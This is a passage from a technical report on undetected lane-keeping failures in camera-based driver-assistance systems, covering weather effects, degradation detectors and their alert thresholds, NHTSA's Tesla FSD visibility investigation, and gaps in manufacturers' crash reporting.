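On wet nights, flat lines had more contrast than on dry days but much lower edge scores. Their edges were blurred, and reflections from traffic signs added false ones. Four of the six flat lines scored below 1. These scores describe the input to simple edge-finding methods, and a neural network might do better by using the rest of the scene. Still, the rain during that survey was light, about 1 mm an hour.

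*OpenLKA* reports that in heavier rain, a car was more than 1.0 m to the right of its lane's centre while lane detection was very weak. Daytime rain therefore tends to produce a missing or low-confidence line, which a recorder can capture if it saves the confidence score. At night, the software could also detect the wrong line because of a long reflection beside the real one.

### Fog, dust and a dirty lens

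Fog and airborne dust scatter light between the road and the camera. The difference in brightness between line and road is multiplied by e^(−σd), where d is the distance to the camera and σ measures how thick the fog or dust is. For a visibility of 100 m, σ is about 0.039 per metre, so the camera receives 68 percent of the original difference from a line 10 m away, 31 percent at 30 m and 10 percent at 60 m. Scattered light from the sky or headlights also makes both line and road look brighter, which lowers the contrast further.

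In fog or dust, the nearest part of the line disappears last. Moderate fog will probably delay detection, because a bend or merge comes into view only when the car is close. If the software needs to be within 30 m of a line to detect it, a car at 65 mph reaches the line about one second after detection. In thick fog or dust, the whole line disappears. This follows from the optics, but few road tests exist to confirm it. Biermeier and colleagues list fog, heavy rain, spray and low sun among the conditions that still need testing. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility also covers glare, fog and airborne dust.

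Dirt on the lens or windshield is too close to the camera to be in focus. A speck 1 mm wide in front of a lens opening 6 mm wide blocks only about 3 percent of the light from any point on the road, so it hardly shows. But a film of dust or a smear of mud can blur the image or hide part of it, and in low sun the dust also scatters light across the picture. NCHRP lists dirty windshields among the things that make markings harder for human drivers to see at night.

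A dirty patch usually weakens or removes the line in the same part of every frame, so a check for sudden changes may not detect it. If the software fills in the missing part from the rest of the image, the record may not show a gap either.

### Worn paint, tar seams and old lines

Faded lines, low contrast between line and pavement, and sharp curves were the most common factors in the failures that Wang and colleagues collected. In one case, a car on white pavement with white lines drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a large truck passed on the left, and the driver had to take over. In a 3.6 m lane, a car 1.9 m wide would have been 5 cm from the left line.

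A large drift does not prove that the software misplaced the lane. An Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide on a sharp curve, which Wang and colleagues attribute to limits on how hard or how quickly the system may steer. In that situation, the car could still record its offset correctly.

Worn paint mostly causes missing lines and lower confidence. Cracks, repairs, tyre marks and old lines are a greater threat to the record's accuracy because the software can follow them instead of the current lane markings. Biermeier and colleagues found that an asphalt patch produced false edges by day but was not visible at night. Someone who inspects the road after dark could therefore miss the cause of a daytime error.

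Zhang and colleagues also tested openpilot in the simulator, running eight scenes five times each at up to 45 mph. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds. In the road-damage scenes, 92 percent of frames counted as failures, and tyre marks led the car into a wall. Zhang and colleagues report no matching figure for openpilot on undamaged roads, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A better comparison comes from a test with a small robot car, which finished 32 of 40 runs on a model road without added shadows or damage, but only 9 of 40 with them.

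Checking the lane's shape can catch some false lines. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a system that tests whether detected lines are plausibly shaped and spaced and whether they match the image. In one example, it rejected false lines of the kind that have led some Teslas to swerve towards concrete barriers. It also rejected a real lane because the right-hand line had faded. False lines that are parallel and the right distance apart could still pass the geometric test.

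### Confidence on real roads

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often cars reported that they had lost the lane. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. For each second, they compared the car's displayed lane status with the driver's steering and with the confidence of openpilot's network, which used a separate windshield camera.

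Because nobody had labelled whether the markings were visible in each second, Yang and colleagues used a latent-class model, which treats the true condition as unknown and estimates each signal's error rate from how often the signals agree. They estimated that markings were poorly visible in 13 percent of seconds. The cars reported "not detected" in only 47 percent of those seconds, while openpilot's confidence was low in 80 percent.

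In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the car never reported a lost lane. When a car reported one, the median delay was zero seconds, so missing reports were a much bigger problem than late ones. The cars sent their lane status over CAN, so a device that copied the messages would have stored "detected" throughout the periods with no report.

Marking type affected the makes differently. On faded lines, Hyundai's status was "not detected" 23 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent on clear lines. Honda's rate rose from 5 to 9 percent, while Toyota's fell from 31 to 21 percent. openpilot's confidence was low in 8 percent of seconds on clear lines, 13 percent on faded lines, 18 percent on low-contrast lines and 24 percent where something hid the line. These differences were not statistically significant after adjustment for speed, lighting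 and other conditions. The systems did not report lost lanes more often at night, and the result for wet roads was too uncertain to interpret.

The silent seconds mattered most when the driver was not steering, which happened for 48 seconds per hour. Over the next three seconds, the car's sideways position varied about 60 percent more than when both systems indicated a visible lane. Some of that variation may be measurement error, because the position came from openpilot's lane lines, which are noisier when confidence is low.

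The 47 percent figure applies to difficult driving, because Yang and colleagues chose a dataset of difficult drives. It may also make the cars look better than they are. In the model, the signals' errors are independent, but two cameras facing the sun can fail together. When Yang and colleagues allowed for shared errors, the estimate fell to between 39 and 45 percent.

### What radar and lidar add

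Lidar provides its own light, so it does not need sunlight. It can detect painted lines because the beads in them reflect laser pulses as well as headlights. On dry pavement in daylight, Biermeier and colleagues measured about five times as much contrast for flat lines with lidar as with the camera. On wet nights, the lidar's contrast was lower than the camera's.

Lidar also has trouble with lines of low retroreflectivity. On a dry night, the flat line with the highest retroreflectivity, 531 mcd/m²/lx, had a lidar contrast of 6.65. Two other flat lines, at about 40 mcd/m²/lx, had contrasts of 0.14 and 0.18. Both also had much less contrast in the night-time camera images, so a line that returns little light can be hard for both sensors to detect.

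Radar works better than either through fog and dust, and it can locate vehicles and guard rails. But ordinary car radar does not show lane lines, because a thin layer of paint reflects radio waves much like the road beneath it. In older track tests with five vehicles, U.S. DOT's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) found that rain and ice affected systems with radar and a camera, though less consistently than they affected a system with only cameras.

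On an open road with no guard rail or other vehicle nearby, a car could be half a metre over the centre line and its radar would have nothing to detect.

### Crossing a lane that has no lines

Many small roads have never had a centre line, so a vehicle's camera has none to detect there in any weather. *Certified Control* describes following lane lines as a social convention in which the lines act as signs, whereas obstacles are physical objects that lidar can detect. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic counts a strip wide enough for one line of cars as a lane, even without markings. In the United States, state traffic laws generally require drivers to keep to the right half of the road if it is wide enough.

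An assessor can measure the road from edge to edge and use its midpoint as the centre line. On a road 5.5 m wide, each half is 2.75 m, and a car 1.9 m wide has about 0.43 m to spare on either side when centred in its half. If gravel or grass makes one edge uncertain by 0.6 m, the midpoint is uncertain by 0.3 m, which is enough to put many small crossings in doubt.

On a road 4 m wide, the same car would have only 5 cm on each side if it kept to its half, and most drivers would use the middle. Crossing the midpoint would then be little evidence of a software failure. The car's response to an oncoming vehicle, or its distance from the pavement edge, would be a better test.

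A map can provide a surveyed centre line, but some navigation maps show only a rough line along the road. The assessor also needs an accurate position for the car, and systems that locate the car by matching detected lane lines to the map cannot work where there are no lines. If a line has worn away, old photographs or road plans may show where it was, and that position may still be the legally relevant one.

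The paths of other vehicles are another possible reference. *Geo-ORBIT* (2025) reconstructs lanes from observed traffic and found 49 to 67 percent of the lanes that people had marked. It missed lanes with little or no traffic, which would be a serious limitation on a quiet rural road. The method also shows where people usually drive, which on a bend may be over the middle of the road.

The assessor should choose the reference before examining the car's path, and state how uncertain that reference is. On an unmarked road, reporting the distance to each pavement edge is also better than reporting only a "lane crossing", because others can then apply a different reference to the same measurements.

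## Testing whether a vehicle notices that it cannot see

If a car's degradation detection recognises glare, the log may at least contain an alert from a drive on which the software misplaced the lane. The alert would not prove a lane crossing, but an investigator would know which minutes to examine. If the detector also misses the glare, the log will contain no such alert.

### How the detectors work

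The most direct approach is to assess the camera image. General image-quality measures score an image from its pixel statistics, without a clean copy for comparison. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, argues that such scores are a poor guide to safety. A hazy image may score badly even though the software can still find every car in it, and a small patch of glare can hide a pedestrian but barely change the score.

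Aher instead trained a neural network on driving photographs with twelve kinds of artificial damage, including fog, glare, blur and a blocked lens. From a single image, the network estimates the severity of each kind on a scale from 0 to 1 and maps the unreliable areas. A formula then combines the severities into a health score between 0 and 1:

H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Here s is the severity of one kind of damage, and k is a weight that Aher set higher for the more dangerous kinds: 1.65 for glare, 1.30 for fog and 0.76 for image compression. Glare of severity 0.3, with nothing else wrong, gives a health score of 0.7^1.65, or about 0.56. Aher classes anything below 0.6 as critical, which could prompt a request for the driver to take over. A plain average of the twelve severities would be only 0.025, because the glare would have little effect on it.

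On artificially damaged images, the health score was off by 0.064 on average. As the damage increased, the score fell below 0.8 before a standard object detector failed, with an average lead of 0.47 severity units across the seven kinds of damage that made the detector fail. How much warning time this gives depends on how quickly conditions worsen. If fog thickens from severity 0 to 1 over 20 seconds, the lead gives more than nine seconds of warning, but a car that leaves a tunnel facing a low sun may cross the same range between two frames. Aher's test on real weather covered fog, rain and snow but not glare, and the detector looked for objects, not lane lines.

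Locating the damage within the image is harder. *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision and language, measured the overlap between the area a detector marked and the area the damage covered, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores reached only 0.19 for medium glare and 0.47 for the strongest glare, compared with 0.68 for thick fog. The glare scores were low partly because the artificial glare spread a faint veil over more than 95 percent of the image, so a detector that marked only the bright centre would score badly even if it had found the part that mattered most. Detection also took 92 milliseconds per frame on one processor core, too slow for a camera that produces a frame every 50 milliseconds.

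A different kind of detector raises an alarm when an image is too unlike the training data. This can catch problems that nobody thought to label, but it may also flag a clear image of an oddly shaped truck. It may miss sun glare on the windshield that hides the lane line if the training data contained many similar images.

Comparing the camera's detections with another sensor's or with a map can measure how far the camera can currently detect things. If radar finds a car 80 m ahead and the camera finds it only at 30 m, the camera's range has probably shrunk. The same is probably true if the camera misses a road sign that the map shows. Aher objects that such checks react late, because the camera must first fail to detect something. They also require a second sensor, which a car with only cameras does not have.

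Checks for consistency over time can also filter out false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a detector that is wrong on 1 percent of clear frames would raise 12 false alarms a minute. If the car waits for three alarms in a row, and errors on different frames are independent, the rate falls to about one every 14 hours. In practice, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so errors come in runs and the filter removes far fewer of them. Waiting also delays real alerts. If the rule requires a full second of bad frames, a car at 65 mph travels 29 m in that time.

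### The price of fewer false alarms

Each of these detectors produces a number, and the manufacturer chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. Suppose the camera is degraded for 1 percent of driving time, or 10 hours in 1,000. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity flags nine of those hours. If it also gives false alerts during 1 percent of the 990 clear hours, that adds 9.9 hours, so only about 48 percent of alert time is correct.

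A manufacturer has good reasons to want fewer false alarms, because they can make the car brake or slow down unnecessarily, and too many may lead drivers to ignore real warnings. Suppose engineers move the threshold, which lowers the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent but also lowers sensitivity to 60 percent.

| Per 1,000 hours of driving | Sensitive setting | Quieter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded hours with an alert | 9 | 6 |
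| Degraded hours without an alert | 1 | 4 |
| Clear hours with an alert | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Clear hours without an alert | 980.1 | 989.0 |
| Share of alert time that is correct | 48% | 86% |
| Share of degraded time missed | 10% | 40% |

The alert log has no entries for the four hours that the quieter setting misses, so a reader cannot distinguish them from the 989 clear hours. To anyone who reads only the log, the quieter setting therefore looks like an improvement, because total alert time falls from 18.9 to 7.0 hours and a much larger share of it is correct.

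Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that never issued an alert would be right for 99 percent of driving time. The sensitive setting is right for 98.9 percent and the quieter one for 99.5 percent.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how much bad weather the test contains. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm compares the model's explanation for a clear image with its explanation for the same image with artificial fog added. In light fog, it caught 76.5 percent of the cases that the study counted as unsafe and raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of the others. In heavy fog, where the alarm matters more, it caught only 60.0 percent, and false alarms rose to 10.2 percent.

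Even so, 84 percent of the heavy-fog alarms were correct, because the published rates imply that about 47 percent of the heavy-fog samples were unsafe. If only 1 percent had been unsafe, about 6 percent of the alarms would have been correct at the same error rates. The alarm also could not run in a car, which has no clear copy of a foggy scene. *Lost in Fog* proposes comparing the explanations for consecutive frames instead, or training a small classifier to predict unsafe paths, but does not validate either method.

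Changing the threshold with the conditions can soften the trade-off. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) did this for an object detector, using a monitor that estimates how the current image damage affects it. In fog, the method set the threshold too low, so the detector found more real objects but also enough false ones to make the overall result slightly worse than with a fixed threshold. The monitor was also less accurate on some kinds of damage that were missing from its training. Its threshold error for images blurred as if through textured glass was 0.110, compared with 0.011 when the training data included such images. For random pixel noise, the difference was small, 0.019 against 0.015. A good result in familiar fog is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform in dust or smoke that was missing from training.

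### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detection system as part of the change. It sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of vehicles at about 2.4 million and described the problem broadly as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

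On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It also narrows the alleged defect, focusing less on how FSD drives in glare than on whether its degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

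In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At Williston, too, the car's record showed an empty road and contained no warning about the truck. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, a second system, which Tesla had built to recognise poor visibility, also failed to give a timely warning.

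Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. In its closing document for the preliminary evaluation (2026), NHTSA repeated the estimate but said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

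Three in nine is a modest result for an update that Tesla started the day after reporting a fatal crash, and "affected" may mean an earlier warning, not a crash avoided. But the result doesn't measure the new detector's sensitivity, because the nine cases are all crashes and exclude every drive on which an alert led the driver to slow down in time. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 70 percent.

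NHTSA is still collecting cases. In December 2025 the agency asked for data on 22 reported incidents (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025), and in early March 2026 it asked about eight more (Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). The upgrade document lists six recent incidents for further analysis. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

Outsiders cannot check Tesla's estimate because its technical answers are confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publication would help competitors improve their technology and investigations, and that hostile parties could use the material to smear the brand. These are ordinary commercial reasons, and Tesla points out that NHTSA has long kept this kind of information private. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records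 that one answer has no public version because all of it is confidential.

### Tesla's answer on glare

Tesla's most detailed public response came on its April 2025 earnings call. An analyst said that glare seemed to blind the camera, and asked how a camera-only system would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. "Actually it does not blind the camera," Elon Musk replied, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He explained that a camera normally passes its readings through an image signal processor, which washes out the picture when the camera points at the sun. He said Tesla's software bypasses that processor and uses "direct photon counting", so a car can drive "pretty much straight at the sun". In fog, he said, the system could see as well as people, and probably slightly better.

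The engineering idea behind this is sound. Suppose a sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed picture keeps 256. A simple conversion would turn each block of 16 sensor levels into one picture level. A bright road at 3,000 and a faint line at 3,007 would both become 187. The line would disappear from the picture, but software that reads the sensor directly could still find it.

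However, direct readings cannot recover a saturated pixel or remove light that the lens has scattered across the image. They may therefore solve part of the glare problem, but testing is needed to show how much. Fog and dust pose a different problem because they weaken the light from the road before it reaches the camera. Musk's claim about fog was also a comparison with human drivers, who have trouble in fog too.

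The claim matters to the investigation because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". The agency says, for example, that a car can clear rain with its wipers, darkness with its headlights, and light shining into the camera with exposure compensation. If photon counting worked as Musk described, much sun glare would arguably fall outside the definition. NHTSA wants to know which hardware and software versions have the feature, and whether it would have improved the response in each crash.

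That last question may be hard to answer by replaying the recordings. If a car saved only processed video, engineers could run new software on that video but could not recreate the sensor readings that the processor had discarded. A fair test of photon counting would need raw readings, or new drives in similar light.

Tesla can also point out that FSD requires a driver to supervise at all times, as a footnote on its website states. NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits, or that they had to intervene. The agency has asked Tesla about 15 public statements that may have given drivers a different impression. In one, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

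NHTSA has not found a defect or published a crash rate for FSD in poor visibility. Calculating a rate from nine crashes in a fleet of 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far those vehicles drove in such conditions. The agency has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate miles driven in glare or fog from miles driven in clear weather.

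### A test plan from NHTSA's questions

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, works well as a test plan for any system that relies on cameras. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, photon counting and the reduction of false alarms. The memo appears to be the latest public document in the case as of early December 2026, so there is no public reply to the requests.

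The letter's first questions on detection require Tesla to list the conditions that weaken the system's ability to plan a path, those in which it detects the problem and keeps driving, and those in which it hands control to the driver. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot detect. This list is the most useful for finding undetected failures, but a manufacturer can include only the conditions it already knows about. Testers should add their own, such as low sun through a dusty windshield, and compare the car's status with the judgement of people who watched the road.

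NHTSA also wants to know the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. A tester can compare these distances with the distance the car needs to stop. From 65 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 60 m. If fog cuts the detection distance for a stopped vehicle to 50 m, the car can't stop in time even if it brakes immediately, so it should already have slowed down or warned the driver.

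**Counting the misses.** NHTSA asks Tesla for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two versions of its detector, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker in the letter. These four counts can fill in a table like the one above. NHTSA also asks for the thresholds and the reasons for any changes to them. For updates that reduced false alarms, Tesla must describe any effect on the rate of missed cases, which an alert log does not show.

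The counts depend on accurate labels. If engineers built a test set by collecting images that had triggered the detector, it would contain no false negatives, and the sensitivity would be 100 percent. Someone has to decide which images are degraded using evidence other than the detector's output. NHTSA's request for samples has a similar gap. It covers ten random training examples of each condition that results in a trigger, but no random examples that did not trigger, where the missed cases would be.

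Measuring sensitivity and false alarms also requires different test drives. If 1 percent of driving is degraded, 1,000 hours of ordinary driving would yield only about 10 useful hours for measuring sensitivity. Testers can measure sensitivity faster by seeking out glare, fog and dust, and use ordinary driving to measure false alarms. If the vehicle detects 90 of 100 separate degraded episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 82 to 95 percent. A hundred frames from a single sunset would not count as 100 episodes, because they show much the same scene.

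NHTSA divides the response into four intervals: from when the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage, from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. For each crash, it also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. The car's own log can provide most of these times, but not when the fog or glare came into view, because the system can't log the obstruction until its detector reacts. A person has to get that time from video or another outside record.

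A useful alert leaves the driver enough time to act. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react at 65 mph, the car travels 44 m before braking begins and another 60 m before it stops. The alert therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver has looked away. An alert one second before impact counts as a true positive in a table of detections, but it comes too late for this driver to even start braking.

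Average delays can also be misleading because they exclude alerts that never came, which were the bigger problem in Yang and colleagues' road data. Testers should report the number of missing alerts alongside the average delay.

**Checking what reaches the driver.** In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had good reasons, for example if the old warning was too alarming for a minor loss of visibility. Such a change doesn't affect the detector's four counts, but it may reduce the number of drivers who notice the alert. If a detector flags 90 percent of degraded episodes and drivers notice 80 percent of its alerts in time, they get a useful warning in 72 percent of episodes. If they notice only half of the alerts, the figure is 45 percent.

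The letter therefore separates visual alerts, alerts with sound, and log entries that the driver never sees. An entry of the last kind shows that the system detected the problem but did not alert the driver.

**Choosing which crashes to count.** NHTSA counts a crash if the vehicle detected reduced visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a consumer alleged it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) had included only vehicle detections and consumer allegations. Adding later assessments matters for testing the detector because they can identify reduced visibility that the vehicle missed. Suppose ten crashes happen in glare and the car detects the glare in six. If investigators count only those six, the detector has a perfect record even though it missed four of the ten.

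The 2026 letter also shortens the period in which FSD must have been active, from the last 30 seconds before the crash to the last 15. This leaves out cases in which the driver took control 20 seconds before impact, perhaps because visibility was already poor. An incident still counts only if there was a physical impact, so the car that drifted over the centre line at sunset and came back would not be included, whatever its detector had recorded.

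## Checking whether a manufacturer's reports are complete

A manufacturer can tell NHTSA about the drift over the centre line at sunset only if a record of it survives every step from the vehicle's drive to the report.

| Step | How the event drops out | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The software misplaces the lane, or no rule covers the event | Stored video, the driver's memory |
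| Connection | The car has no signal, or a crash has damaged its antenna | The car's own storage |
| Upload | The car sends only certain kinds of record | The car's own storage, until it overwrites them |
| Label | The record does not state what happened or which system was driving | The manufacturer's database |
| Search | Staff search for words or codes that the record lacks | The manufacturer's database |
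| Duty to report | The event does not meet the regulator's definition | The manufacturer's database, complaints |
| Publication | The manufacturer redacts the details | The regulator's full copy |

A failure that the car does not detect does not trigger a recording. The later reporting steps lose events that the car did record, so a manufacturer can fix those losses without improving the car's perception.

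Losses at each stage of reporting compound. Suppose the cars in a fleet cross the centre line 1,000 times. Triggers fire in 500 cases, the cars upload 90 percent of those entries, 80 percent of the uploads get a usable label, and a later search finds 75 percent of the labelled records. The manufacturer ends up finding 270 of the 1,000 crossings. If it tested only the search, it would measure a 75 percent success rate and miss the 640 crossings that never got a usable label.

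A driver can bypass all of these steps by complaining to NHTSA directly, but only if the driver noticed the drift.

### What companies must report

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in 2021, because its sources of timely crash notifications were limited and differed between manufacturers. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes car makers, parts suppliers, operators of driverless vehicles, and software developers such as comma.ai, the company behind openpilot. Owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

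The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact. The automation must have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. An attempt to switch the system on also counts as "engaged", even if the system did not turn on.

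Whether the company must report then depends on the level of automation and on the harm. These examples assume that the company knows of the event:

| Event with the system engaged | Driver assistance system (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Car crosses the centre line and returns, with no impact | No report | No report |
| Car scrapes a guard rail, causing $3,000 of damage, and drives on | No report | Monthly report |
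| Car hits a guard rail and needs a tow, with no injury or airbag deployment | No report | Within five days |
| Oncoming driver swerves to avoid the car, hits a tree and goes to hospital | Within five days | Within five days |
| Car knocks over a cyclist and damages the bicycle | Within five days | Within five days |

A death or an airbag deployment in any of the vehicles also starts the five-day deadline at either level. The order doesn't cover a lane crossing with no impact, however far the car went over the line, although California has added its own reporting requirements.

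Regulators usually hear of such events from the public. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three links to video footage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents, none of which involved a crash or were reported by the manufacturer.

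The five days start when the company has "notice", which the order defines broadly. A news story, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a phone call is enough, even if the company has not verified the facts. A company therefore cannot wait for the car's own data to confirm a complaint, but the order does not require it to look for crashes it has not heard of. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a public guide to the data, adds that a company must pass on new information it receives after filing but need not gather further details.

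The 2025 amendment also made a month without a filing harder to interpret. Earlier versions required companies to file every month, even when they had nothing new to report. Now those companies file nothing, so the lack of a filing could mean that there were no crashes or that the company's reporting system had broken down. When two companies know of the same crash, usually only one has to report it. That reduces paperwork, but a second report could have exposed a crash that the other company had missed.

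Tesla executives argue that the order is unfair because it makes the company's safety record look worse than it is (MPR News, 2025). They are partly right, because raw crash counts cannot be used to rank manufacturers. Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who studied the reports, recalled "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas", but NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telematics may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. If two companies each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 80 and the other of 20, the first looks four times as dangerous. The order also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. However, the executives' objection does not address whether Tesla reported all of its own crashes.

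### Crashes that telematics miss

The best public evidence on crashes that manufacturers do not know about comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, EA22002, which led to a recall in December 2023. The closing report, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), concludes that Tesla is unaware of some crashes involving Autopilot, including severe ones. A car can notify Tesla only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes with a "pyrotechnic deployment", in which a small explosive charge inflates an airbag, tightens a seat belt or lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian.

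Only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in NHTSA's 2021 data included an airbag deployment. If Autopilot crashes followed the same pattern, about 82 percent would involve no airbag deployment. Tesla would learn of some of these because a seat belt can tighten when no airbag deploys, but it would miss some of the rest because of a missing signal or a broken antenna. No airbag deployed in the fatal impact at Williston.

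The threshold also does not match the order's reporting criteria. A car that knocks down a cyclist at low speed may not set off an airbag or other pyrotechnic device, yet the crash is reportable. Tesla would then learn of it only if the driver, the cyclist's lawyer or the police called. NHTSA did find crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telematics, but its report does not give the number, so the size of the gap cannot be determined from it.

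Most other manufacturers NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so their records may well be less complete than Tesla's.

NHTSA depended on Tesla's data as well. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 510 most recent, they worked mainly from Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. Where these were unavailable, they used Tesla's list of what material existed to decide how confident to be in their assessment. They set aside 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate.

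A short time window can also leave crashes out of a count. In a letter, Senator Markey's office criticises Tesla's published safety comparison for FSD, which counts a crash only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before. The federal order uses 30 seconds. In 55 crashes from the Autopilot investigation's detailed review, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A five-second rule could therefore have missed up to 12 of the 55.

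### Missing labels and late reports

A manufacturer must also be able to identify the relevant crashes in the records it receives. During the poor-visibility investigation that became EA26002, Tesla said limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it studied. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published details. For example, a crash record might show that some automation was on but not whether it was FSD. A search for FSD crashes would then miss the record even though Tesla had the video.

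NHTSA's count for that case suggests that questioning a manufacturer directly can turn up crashes missing from published reports. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the order or from the media, and of the other two from the manufacturer. Those two may not have met the order's criteria, so their absence from the published reports does not prove that Tesla broke the reporting rules.

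Other reports arrived late. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, after noticing that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. At the time, Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Many of the reports came in a single batch and the others arrived gradually. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 of them. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it says it has since fixed.

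One number on that list, 13781-7181, also appears among the crashes in the poor-visibility investigation. Late reporting can therefore delay evidence of a particular defect, and until a report arrives, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is late or missing. Tesla reported the fatal FSD crash of November 2023 about seven months afterwards, but the legal deadline depends on when the company learned of the crash, so a long gap alone does not establish a violation.

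In October 2025 NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter that goes through Tesla's reporting process step by step. The agency asked for the date Tesla first had notice of each crash and an explanation of the delay. It also asked Tesla to explain some of the sources named in the late reports, including "Data Privacy Request", "Employee Verbal Notification", "Internal Data Process Review" and "NTSB". If Tesla's reporting staff learned of a crash from an employee's remark or from another federal agency, the routine process had probably missed it.

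Preliminary information suggested that faults in one or more of the cars' communication modules had affected at least some of the late reports, and NHTSA asks which modules and which crashes were involved. Tesla must list every outage since August 2021 that may have affected its reporting, including failures of the software that searches its databases. Some data sources had not been identifying incidents as intended, so Tesla had begun to reprocess "older data", according to the letter. NHTSA asks whether that work is finished and whether any other source may still be incomplete.

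NHTSA asks what Tesla does when complaints or lawsuits contain allegations that its other data, such as telematics, do not corroborate. This is the question most relevant to undetected failures. Suppose a driver reports that the car crossed the centre line and forced an oncoming car into a ditch, badly hurting its driver. If the software had misplaced the lane, the telematics would show the car in its lane. A company that dropped the complaint for that reason would be using the faulty record to dismiss the only evidence of the error, and would be ignoring the order's definition of notice. NHTSA does not accuse Tesla of this in the letter, but it does ask why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered.

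NHTSA originally set a deadline of 21 November 2025 for the answers, then extended it to 16 January 2026. The audit was still open in March 2026.

### Searching for traffic violations

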